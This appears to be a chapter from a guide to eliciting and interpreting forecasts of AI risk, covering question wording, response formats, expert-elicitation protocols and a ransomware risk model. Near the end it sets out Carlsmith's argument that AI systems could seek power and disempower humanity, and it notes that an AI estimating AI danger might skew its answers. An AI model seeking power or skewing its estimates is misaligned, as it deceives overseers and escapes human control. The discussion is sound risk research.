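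An ordinary conditional question does not isolate a policy's effect on risk. If someone asks how likely catastrophe is given that the United States requires testing of AI systems by 2030, a forecaster may reason that Congress would pass such a law only after a frightening accident. The law would then lower the risk but also be evidence that the risk was high, and the two effects on the forecast could cancel. The concerned group's median in the 2023 collaboration was the same with and without mandatory testing, but we can't tell from this whether its members thought testing was useless.

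Some surveys state a baseline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who attended a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded AI development". After the event, the median estimate among 89 of them was 70%. People who chose to attend such a talk, and had just heard it, would probably give higher numbers than AI researchers whatever the wording, so the difference between this figure and AI Impacts' 5% does not measure the effect of the baseline. But the baseline can matter a lot. Someone who believes the 70%, and who thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will impede development enough to reduce the risk to 5%, has an overall estimate of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5%, or 18%. "Unimpeded" is also ambiguous, because it could mean no new rules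 or the repeal of existing ones.

A question that fixes all four choices might read, "If no government adds to the AI rules in force on 1 January 2027, how likely is it that, before 2051, more than 10% of the people then alive will die within a five-year period in events that would not have happened without AI systems?" The organiser would then ask the question again with a named policy in force from 1 January 2027.

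### Percentages and "1 in X"

People can give very different answers to the same well-defined question depending on the format in which they have to answer. Alongside its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. When they answered in percentages, their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then went back to the same sample and first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

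| Public median by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after the examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The institute changed both the notation and the examples, though people often describe this as a switch from percentages to odds. A blank followed by a percent sign may suggest whole numbers between 1 and 100, and a list of rare events may suggest that the right answer is another rare event. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people chose the lowest probability listed. Those respondents may only have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the form. Separating the two effects would require two more groups, one that saw the examples and answered in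 percentages, and one that wrote "1 in X" without any examples.

Seeing real probabilities before answering does not by itself make people's lower estimates more believable. If the risk of extinction by 2100 were 1 in 15 million and continued at that rate, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, longer than animals have existed. But the percentages may be just as arbitrary. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%.

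AI Impacts doubts that this problem explains its own median of 5%. A researcher whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. This is a good argument against rounding, but the public's median for extinction from all causes was also 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts' stronger argument is that if a few examples of rare events were enough to lower people's estimates, those who had thought longest about the subject should have already come across some and lowered theirs. Yet their numbers were similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. As of September 2024 the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew how far their estimates would fall.

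*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, as counts out of a fixed number. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because some readers take 1 in 700 for a larger risk than 1 in 500. As counts out of a fixed number, the tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 would be 300 in 10,000 for the experts and 38 in 10,000 for the superforecasters.

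The format of the answer box also affects the answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared a blank for a percentage, a visual scale from 0% to 100%, and the same scale with a magnifier that appeared when the respondent clicked. Both scales produced fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100% than the blank did, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers, and the answers matched health behaviour and outcomes slightly better. A magnifier might help people distinguish 0.1% from 1% when they estimate the risk of extinction, although the study asked about health risks, which are much more familiar.

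### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A survey about when something will happen can use either of two formats. In the fixed-years format, organisers supply dates and ask how likely the event is by each one. In the fixed-probabilities format, they supply probabilities such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and ask for the year by which the event is that likely to have happened. Both formats collect points on the same curve, so someone who names 2050 as the year for 50% should also say 50% when asked about 2050.

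AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one question format for the whole survey. In practice, people asked for the probability of advanced AI by fixed years have given later dates than people asked for the years when that probability reaches fixed levels. One possible reason is that asking when the probability will reach 90% implies that it will, while asking for the probability by 2045 lets respondents give a low number.

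Neither format is clearly right. An organiser can give each format to half the respondents and publish both results, so that readers see how much the results depend on the format. Another option is to give every respondent both formats. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people for a series of surveys in which each person answered two sets of forecasting questions twice, with the formats swapped the second time.

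### The panel's 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asked the experts what percentage of panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The average answer for that scenario was 23%. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, although it had not asked the experts how likely this was.

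Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). A second critic, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as titotal, then showed that the institute had mixed up three quantities. The text of its report gave the probability that progress would be rapid, a footnote described the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked for the share of panellists who would choose it.

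To see why the probability of rapid progress differs from the probability of a "rapid" verdict, take titotal's example of an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. This expert expects the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it is not. The probability of a "rapid" verdict is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

so the expert should answer 36%. Most of the increase comes from false alarms, since the panel has many more chances to be wrong about a world without rapid progress. Even if the panel errs only 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is 28%.

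The calculation can also be reversed. If an expert answers r, and expects the panel to say "rapid" with probability a when progress is rapid and b when it is not, then the expert's own probability of rapid progress is (r − b)/(a − b). An expert who answered 23% and had the same opinion of the panel would believe that rapid progress was only 4% likely. With the 10% error rates, an expert who gave the same answer would believe it was 16% likely. The institute had not asked its experts for a and b, so it could not calculate their own probabilities.

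Asking for the share of panellists also causes difficulty because the best answer depends on how the institute penalises errors. Suppose the expert expects 90% of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. If the institute penalises the square of the error, as titotal reports it does, the best answer is the average of the two weighted by their probabilities, which is again 36%. The expert does not expect that share in either case. If the institute penalised the size of the error itself, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. One respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted misreading it.

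The institute's original reading is correct in the special case where nearly all the experts will agree. Bouchard imagines asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will know whether it has, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who gives an eruption a 23% chance therefore minimises the expected squared error by answering 23%. Experts are much less likely to agree on whether AI progress has been rapid.

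The institute's defence of the design is better than its first description of the result. It wants to measure its panellists' accuracy, and it can't score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone rules on what counts as rapid. Karger also argued that people with fixed opinions can still make useful predictions about the panel. If Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what his peers will say is still informative. But titotal replies that readers can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel when he gives only one number. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

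By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text, which now describes 23% as the average forecast of the share of panellists who will choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had other support, and titotal did not dispute this. The result is still hard to interpret because nobody knows which question each respondent had in mind. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, then separately for the panel's most common verdict and the share who would agree if progress were rapid. The institute could score the last two answers.

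Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and that panellists could not choose a scenario with less. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard's doubts about software now look mistaken, since by late 2026 AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The objection to the design still holds, because offering three options may lead people to treat the middle one as normal. Expertise offers little protection against the effects of wording. As Bouchard points out, researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave median dates 69 years apart depending on whether machines had to master all human tasks or all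 human occupations.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Forecasters can wait until 2030 for a panel's verdict, but those asked about 2100 need feedback before the outcome is known. The tournament's payments for predicting other participants' answers were a simple form of a method called reciprocal scoring. In the full version, organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's probabilities. The scores are ready in days. Each team predicts a probability rather than a share of votes, so the method avoids the panel's confusion between the two.

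Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the reasoning in plain language. Teams that cannot confer need something to coordinate on. If each team expects the other to aim for the truth, its best prediction of the other's answer is its own best estimate of the truth. A team that thinks a risk is 2% likely, and faces equally skilled opponents with the same information, should predict that they will answer 2%.

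Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions that did resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule, which rewarded them for predicting the events. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try to be accurate, but weaker evidence about risks far below 1% or dates decades away, where forecasters have had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

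The method also works only if the teams have no easier way to coordinate. If both teams know a famous estimate, or both expect lazy guesses at round numbers, they can score well without thinking about the risk. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They consider this danger greater for questions about the effects of policies, because no one can later observe what would have happened otherwise.

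The public survey shows how much a shared anchor could skew estimates. Two teams drawn from its respondents could each have predicted about 2% for extinction from AI if given the percentage form, or 1 in 30 million if given the other form. Under reciprocal scoring, they would have scored well with either form, although the answers differ by a factor of 600,000.

Rewarding forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts can also hide dissent. A forecaster who privately believes the probability is 25%, but knows that the other team consists of sceptics, earns more by predicting 0.1%. In a dispute where the minority may be right, organisers also need each person's own estimate. Karger and his co-authors recommend collecting both, and using short-term questions to check how closely the predictions of other people's forecasts match what happens.

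### A checklist

Before sending out a question, an organiser can check the following:

1. **Outcome.** Give a threshold that a stranger could apply, and don't call the result "extinction" if the question also covered disempowerment.
2. **Deadline.** Name a date. If the question is about timing, give half the respondents fixed years and half fixed probabilities.
3. **Cause.** Say whether an AI-designed pathogen or a war fought with AI weapons counts.
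4. **Policy.** State which rules the forecaster should assume. To evaluate a policy, ask for the risk with and without it, from the same starting date.
5. **Format.** For risks below 1%, use counts out of a fixed number. If the form includes examples of other risks, vary them between respondents and report how much the answers move.
6. **Whose belief.** Ask for the person's own probability before asking what others will say, and report the two separately.
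7. **Trial run.** Have a few people explain aloud what they think the question means, as AI Impacts does. Then have someone else compare the sentence meant for publication with the question that respondents saw.

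## Collecting estimates and uncertainty ranges from experts

An organiser who has settled the wording of a question still has to decide whom to ask and how. Suppose the question is how many ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's files until the victim pays) will succeed against small companies next year if criminals have full use of the best available AI. If the organiser emailed ten security specialists and averaged their replies, the average would not show which of them had misread the question, guessed or copied a well-known report, or how wrong the average itself might be. Four structured procedures deal with these problems. They differ in whether the experts talk to one another, whether anyone tests the experts' accuracy, and how the answers are combined.

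### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It runs as follows:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts answer again and change whatever they like.
4. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop moving, or for a number of rounds fixed in advance.

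When experts submit estimates remotely and anonymously over several rounds, a panel can have hundreds of members, and they can't tell which answer came from the most senior person. But members may move towards the middle only because it is the middle. If nine specialists expect 500 attacks and the tenth, who has seen an insurer's unpublished claims data, expects 5,000, the other nine should move a long way towards the tenth. A chart that shows the tenth as an outlier encourages the tenth to move towards them instead. Convergence between rounds is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless members also share their reasons.

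### The Sheffield framework

Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, statisticians at the University of Sheffield, designed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) for a small group that meets with a trained facilitator.

1. The group goes through a dossier of the available evidence.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median (the value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of) and quartiles, which divide each half equally again.
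3. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and shows everyone the curves.
4. The experts explain why their curves differ.
5. The group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Nobody has to give up their own view.
6. The facilitator reads back what the curve implies, such as a 5% chance of more than 9,000 attacks, and the group adjusts it if that seems wrong.

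SHELF produces a full distribution, with the reasoning behind it, that a risk model can use directly. Each quantity requires a skilled facilitator and a lot of expert time. SHELF also depends on the experts agreeing about what an impartial observer would think, and the two sides in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk disagreed even about which of them was making the extraordinary claim. The method is much better suited to questions about ransomware than to questions about extinction.

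### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, proposed testing experts and weighting their estimates by the results. The organiser mixes the real questions with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. A seed question for the ransomware panel might be how many attacks a national police force recorded last quarter, if the force has not yet published the figure.

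For every question, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These cut the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should land in the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the shares observed on the seed questions sᵢ. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

If an expert is well calibrated, 2N × D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a value at least as large as the one observed.

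A second score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. For each question, the analyst takes a span slightly wider than the full range of the experts' answers and calculates the fraction rᵢ of it that each of the expert's bins covers. The information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, and the organiser can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

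In an invented example, three experts answer 20 seed questions. For each expert, the true answers outside the 90% ranges are split evenly between above and below, and those inside are split evenly around the medians. Experts A and B give ranges that cover a fifth of the span, and expert C gives ranges that cover a tenth.

| Expert | Truths outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Share of total weight |
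|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 61% |
| B | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 38% |
| C | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 0.6% |

Expert B missed twice as often as expected but loses little weight, because four misses could easily be bad luck. Expert C's ranges are half as wide, which raises the information score by about half, but eight misses reduce the weight to almost zero. Under this rule, an expert can't make up for overconfidence by giving narrow ranges.

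*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 73 studies in which weighting experts by performance improved group judgements. But the seed questions used to measure performance have to test the skill that the real question demands, and nobody can write such questions for human extinction. There is no series of comparable extinctions to draw them from, and every expert already knows that humanity has survived so far. An organiser could instead use questions about next year's AI benchmarks. However, the AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did not clearly differ in near-term accuracy, so weights based on such questions would probably have treated the two groups much alike and left their disagreement unresolved.

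### IDEA and the four-step question

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions.

1. **Investigate.** The experts clarify the question, look into it alone and give private estimates.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows them one another's estimates, and they compare evidence and look for different readings of the question.
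3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second estimates with a formula.

In the IDEA protocol, experts talk, as they do in SHELF, but nobody tries to bring them to agreement. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) also recommends holding back background data until after the first round, because experts may anchor on it. SHELF starts with a dossier so that nobody overlooks known evidence. IDEA's order makes more sense when the organiser wants to learn how far the experts differ before they influence one another. IDEA can be run entirely by email, and the guide allows two to six weeks for 20 to 30 questions, after up to four months of preparation.

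For a quantity, the organiser asks each expert four things in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the limits first so that they consider the extremes before committing to a best guess. For the probability of a single event, the organiser drops the fourth step because few people can say how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

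Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. The usual method stretches each side of the range in proportion to the target confidence divided by the stated confidence:

new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × target/stated

new upper limit = best guess + (highest − best guess) × target/stated

Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 successful attacks a week, and the expert is 60% confident that the true number is between 6 and 18. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 10 − 4 × 1.5 = 4, and the upper limit becomes 10 + 8 × 1.5 = 22.

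Rescaling puts all the ranges on one chart, but assumes that confidence grows in proportion to width. Experts usually consider extreme values less likely, so each extra point of confidence takes more width than the one before. If the expert's belief has a bell shape, stretched to the right to match the uneven range, then 4 to 22 contains only about 79% of it. A true 90% range would run from about 2 to 26. Rescaling can also produce impossible values, such as a negative number of attacks. Someone who needs reliable 90% limits should ask for them directly or fit a distribution and show it to the expert.

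The IDEA protocol has been tested on questions with known answers more often than most such protocols. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and the second round improved on the first. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that the protocol also did well against prediction markets in early studies. All of these tests used questions that resolve fairly soon.

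An organiser can combine the methods, for example by adding Cooke's seed questions to an IDEA exercise. For a panel of hundreds, Delphi may be the only practical choice.

### Why stated ranges are too narrow

Ranges will tend to be too narrow whichever protocol an organiser uses. In a doctoral dissertation on the problem, Haran cites research in which people's 90% ranges contained the right answer only about half the time. Expertise doesn't prevent this. In an experiment, information technology professionals and students were about equally overconfident. The midpoints of the professionals' ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

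People often give ranges that are too narrow, partly because of how they build them. Someone who starts from a best guess of 600 attacks and works downwards may stop at 450, the first number that seems low enough. Someone who starts from zero and works upwards may stop at 200, the first number that seems possible. Both might accept that anything between 200 and 450 could happen, but only the second person's range includes those numbers. People also want to be helpful, and "between 10 and 100,000" feels like a refusal to answer.

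Welsh and Begg (2015), in *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation*, tested a way to produce ranges by gradually narrowing a wide span of values. They asked 158 oil-industry staff to forecast prices, share values and weather 7 and 28 days ahead. On some questions, participants named a minimum and maximum that they were certain would contain the result. On others, a computer showed them two values at a time from the span and asked which was closer to the truth. If a participant chose one and reported the highest level of confidence, the program discarded the part of the span closer to the other. The range was what remained after ten comparisons. A range that someone is certain of should always contain the result, but the ranges people named directly missed it just over 25% of the time, compared with just under 7% for those built by comparison.

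In the comparison format, the organiser must choose the outer span, and if it is too small, experts may be unable to give a range that contains the true value. This happened with silver prices in the American part of the experiment. Some participants could not have captured the true price whatever they chose, so Welsh and Begg left the question out of the American results. In a survey about AI, an organiser who thinks a tenfold rise in cyberattacks is impossible could set a span that excludes it, which would prevent every expert from including it in their range.

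The four-step question also helps. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it on epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists in three small studies. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but less so than people in earlier research. In the two studies that compared formats, four steps led to less overconfidence than three, though the estimated benefit ranged from almost nothing to very large. The advantage may come from letting experts choose their own level of confidence. In another experiment, people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide.

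In Haran's method, the organiser divides all possible values into intervals, the expert says how likely each interval is, and the analyst works out the range from the answers, so the expert is never asked for its limits. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice found in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* that less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence among business students forecasting American football. Experts on AI risk rarely get the weekly results that football forecasters do, so any improvement may be harder to keep.

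### Nine experts on ransomware

The research organisation SaferAI used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and uses estimates from human experts for one of them, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

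The model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The probability of success is a product of the probabilities of several steps, such as breaking in and running malicious code. The experts estimated how each factor would change as AI improved. Murray and colleagues described each level of capability by the hardest task that the AI could solve in one of two sets of hacking problems, and asked what the factor's value would be if criminals had that AI. There were 50 estimates to make, one for each of ten factors at five levels of capability, and each included a best guess, lower and upper limits, a confidence level and reasons. Superforecasters then led a discussion, after which the experts made all the estimates again.

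The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This partly reflects real uncertainty about what more capable AI would do, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it is also partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds half the time, an expert can at most double its probability, but could multiply the number of attackers by twenty. The smaller disagreement about probabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts understood those factors better.

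Some individual answers also appeared to contain mistakes. One expert gave a value a third as large as the baseline without AI, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI capability, from solving the easiest task to solving the hardest. Either answer could still reflect a real opinion, so an analyst should ask the expert before correcting or deleting it.

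Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between width and distance, which would be 1 if width always rose with distance. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. They suggest that some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others may have been consistently over- or underconfident. A low correlation is only a reason to look more closely, because an expert with better information than the rest may be right to give a narrow range far from the average.

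They advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, which is reasonable given nine volunteers and one fully elicited scenario. The exercise is more useful for showing where further work would be worthwhile. The number of attackers and the damage they cause look like better places to start than another round of probability estimates.

### What 272 experts agreed on

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three Delphi rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

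The experts rated how vulnerable and how responsible different groups are on scales from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted the experts as agreeing on an item if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. By that rule, the experts largely agreed that AI users and the public are the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments are the most responsible. Agreement was most common at the ends of the scale. The experts agreed on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

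The scale probably explains part of that difference. People who disagree about a moderately vulnerable group can rate it higher or lower, while people who think a group is more than extremely vulnerable still have to tick 5. Final agreement also doesn't show that the rounds persuaded anyone, since many experts may have agreed from the start. Later questionnaires came with each person's previous answers filled in, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged.

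To estimate severity, the experts used a format much like Haran's. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. When the experts assumed that organisations would add no new safeguards, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% when they assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

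Those averages don't show the experts' main disagreement. The experts' overall severity scores clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, including misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues did not apply their agreement rule to these answers, because it doesn't suit probabilities spread over several levels. An average of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone says 21.5%, or from one in which half say 3% and half say 40%. The published 95% interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it shows only how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts. A minister should also ask for the full spread of answers.

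### Too few experts, and simulated ones

SaferAI's difficulty recruiting experts is likely to recur. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists considered where the estimates for risk models could come from. Participants thought useful answers required people who understood both AI and the field under threat, such as cybersecurity or biology, and that very few people did. Superforecasters might fill some of the gap, but participants doubted whether generalists could judge, for example, how much a particular AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

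The work is also tedious. A single model can take each expert up to a month of part-time effort, according to the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and relied on these simulated experts for the eight scenarios its human panel did not cover.

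On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the risk model multiplies its factors, and the humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as high. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. This could reflect real agreement, but one language model simulated all five, so they share its training and may share its mistakes. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

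None of this shows which group was right, since nobody knows the true values. The companion paper reports that the simulated estimates rise with the difficulty of the benchmark and respond sensibly when attackers or defenders get stronger. These tests show that the estimates are consistent with one another, but not that they are accurate. Newer language models may do better. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that a system estimating the danger from AI is one of the systems being assessed and could eventually have reasons to skew its answers, a problem that gets worse as models become more capable. They also expect policymakers to trust such estimates less than human ones, even when both are equally accurate.

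For now, simulated experts are probably most useful before an organiser consults human ones. The organiser can use them to find ambiguous questions and to see which factors most affect the overall estimate, then focus the human experts' limited time on those factors. The simulated estimates have a narrow spread, so they are a poor substitute for a real panel's uncertainty range.

### What to record besides the number

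Saeri and colleagues also asked about harm to AI systems themselves, and the experts rated that risk low. But their written comments showed that many had struggled with the question, because the severity scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. When rating who was responsible, some considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings at face value.

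A useful record therefore has several fields besides the estimate. One expert's entry for the ransomware question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First estimate | 300 to 2,000 successful attacks, best guess 600, 70% confident |
| Second estimate | 400 to 4,000, best guess 900, 70% confident |
| Reason for the change | Another expert pointed out that police figures leave out victims who pay quietly |
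| Main reasons | AI speeds up break-ins, but laundering the ransom still limits how many attacks a group can run |
| Evidence used | Two years of police figures; one insurer's report |
| Assumptions | Paying a ransom remains legal |
| What would change it | If a group runs whole attacks without human operators, best guess rises to 2,500 |

The evidence field helps the analyst spot double counting. If six of nine experts rely on the same insurer's report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and an error in the report would affect all six. The assumptions field shows whether two experts disagree about AI or only about whether governments will ban ransom payments. The organiser can use the last field to decide when to ask again. If investigators find a group running attacks without human operators, the organiser can go back first to the experts who said this would change their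 minds and check whether it has.

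## Breaking an estimate into its premises

An expert who lists the assumptions behind an estimate can break it down further by giving each assumption a probability. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% and 44% might disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, or whether people could recover after losing control for a while. Comparing their probabilities for each assumption, rather than only their totals, shows where they disagree.

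### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known breakdown comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy. It covers one kind of danger, in which AI systems try to gain and keep power over people in ways that nobody intended. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
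2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
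6. This is an existential catastrophe, which here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the chance that all six hold is the product:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on these numbers and offers them mainly to make disagreement more productive. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new probabilities for the premises. Even if the first premise were certain, the total would have risen only to 7.9% with the others unchanged. Only the third and fifth premises, both originally at 40%, were low enough that raising either one alone could have doubled the total.

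### Where the reviewers part ways

Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen reviewers for their own probabilities for the premises. The reviewers included Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both later worked at OpenAI, and the philosopher David Wallace. Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the same questions to superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the superforecasters' medians.

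| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is feasible | 65% | 25% | 77% | 10% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 40% | 75% | 30% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 20% | 95% | 75% | 5% |
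| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | no answer | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.5% | 44% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Total as stated | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 2% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's product is 84 times Aschenbrenner's. Since both are products, the ratio between them is the product of the ratios for the six premises:

3.08 × 1.13 × 1.88 × 1.38 × 4.75 × 1.96 ≈ 84

The largest factor comes from the fifth premise. Kokotajlo thinks that AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would almost certainly go on to disempower humanity. Aschenbrenner expects correction to be fairly easy, because many actors would have powerful AI and people could use better cybersecurity and control over computing power. Someone trying to bring the two closer together should therefore ask about recovery from serious failures before incentives, on which they nearly agree.

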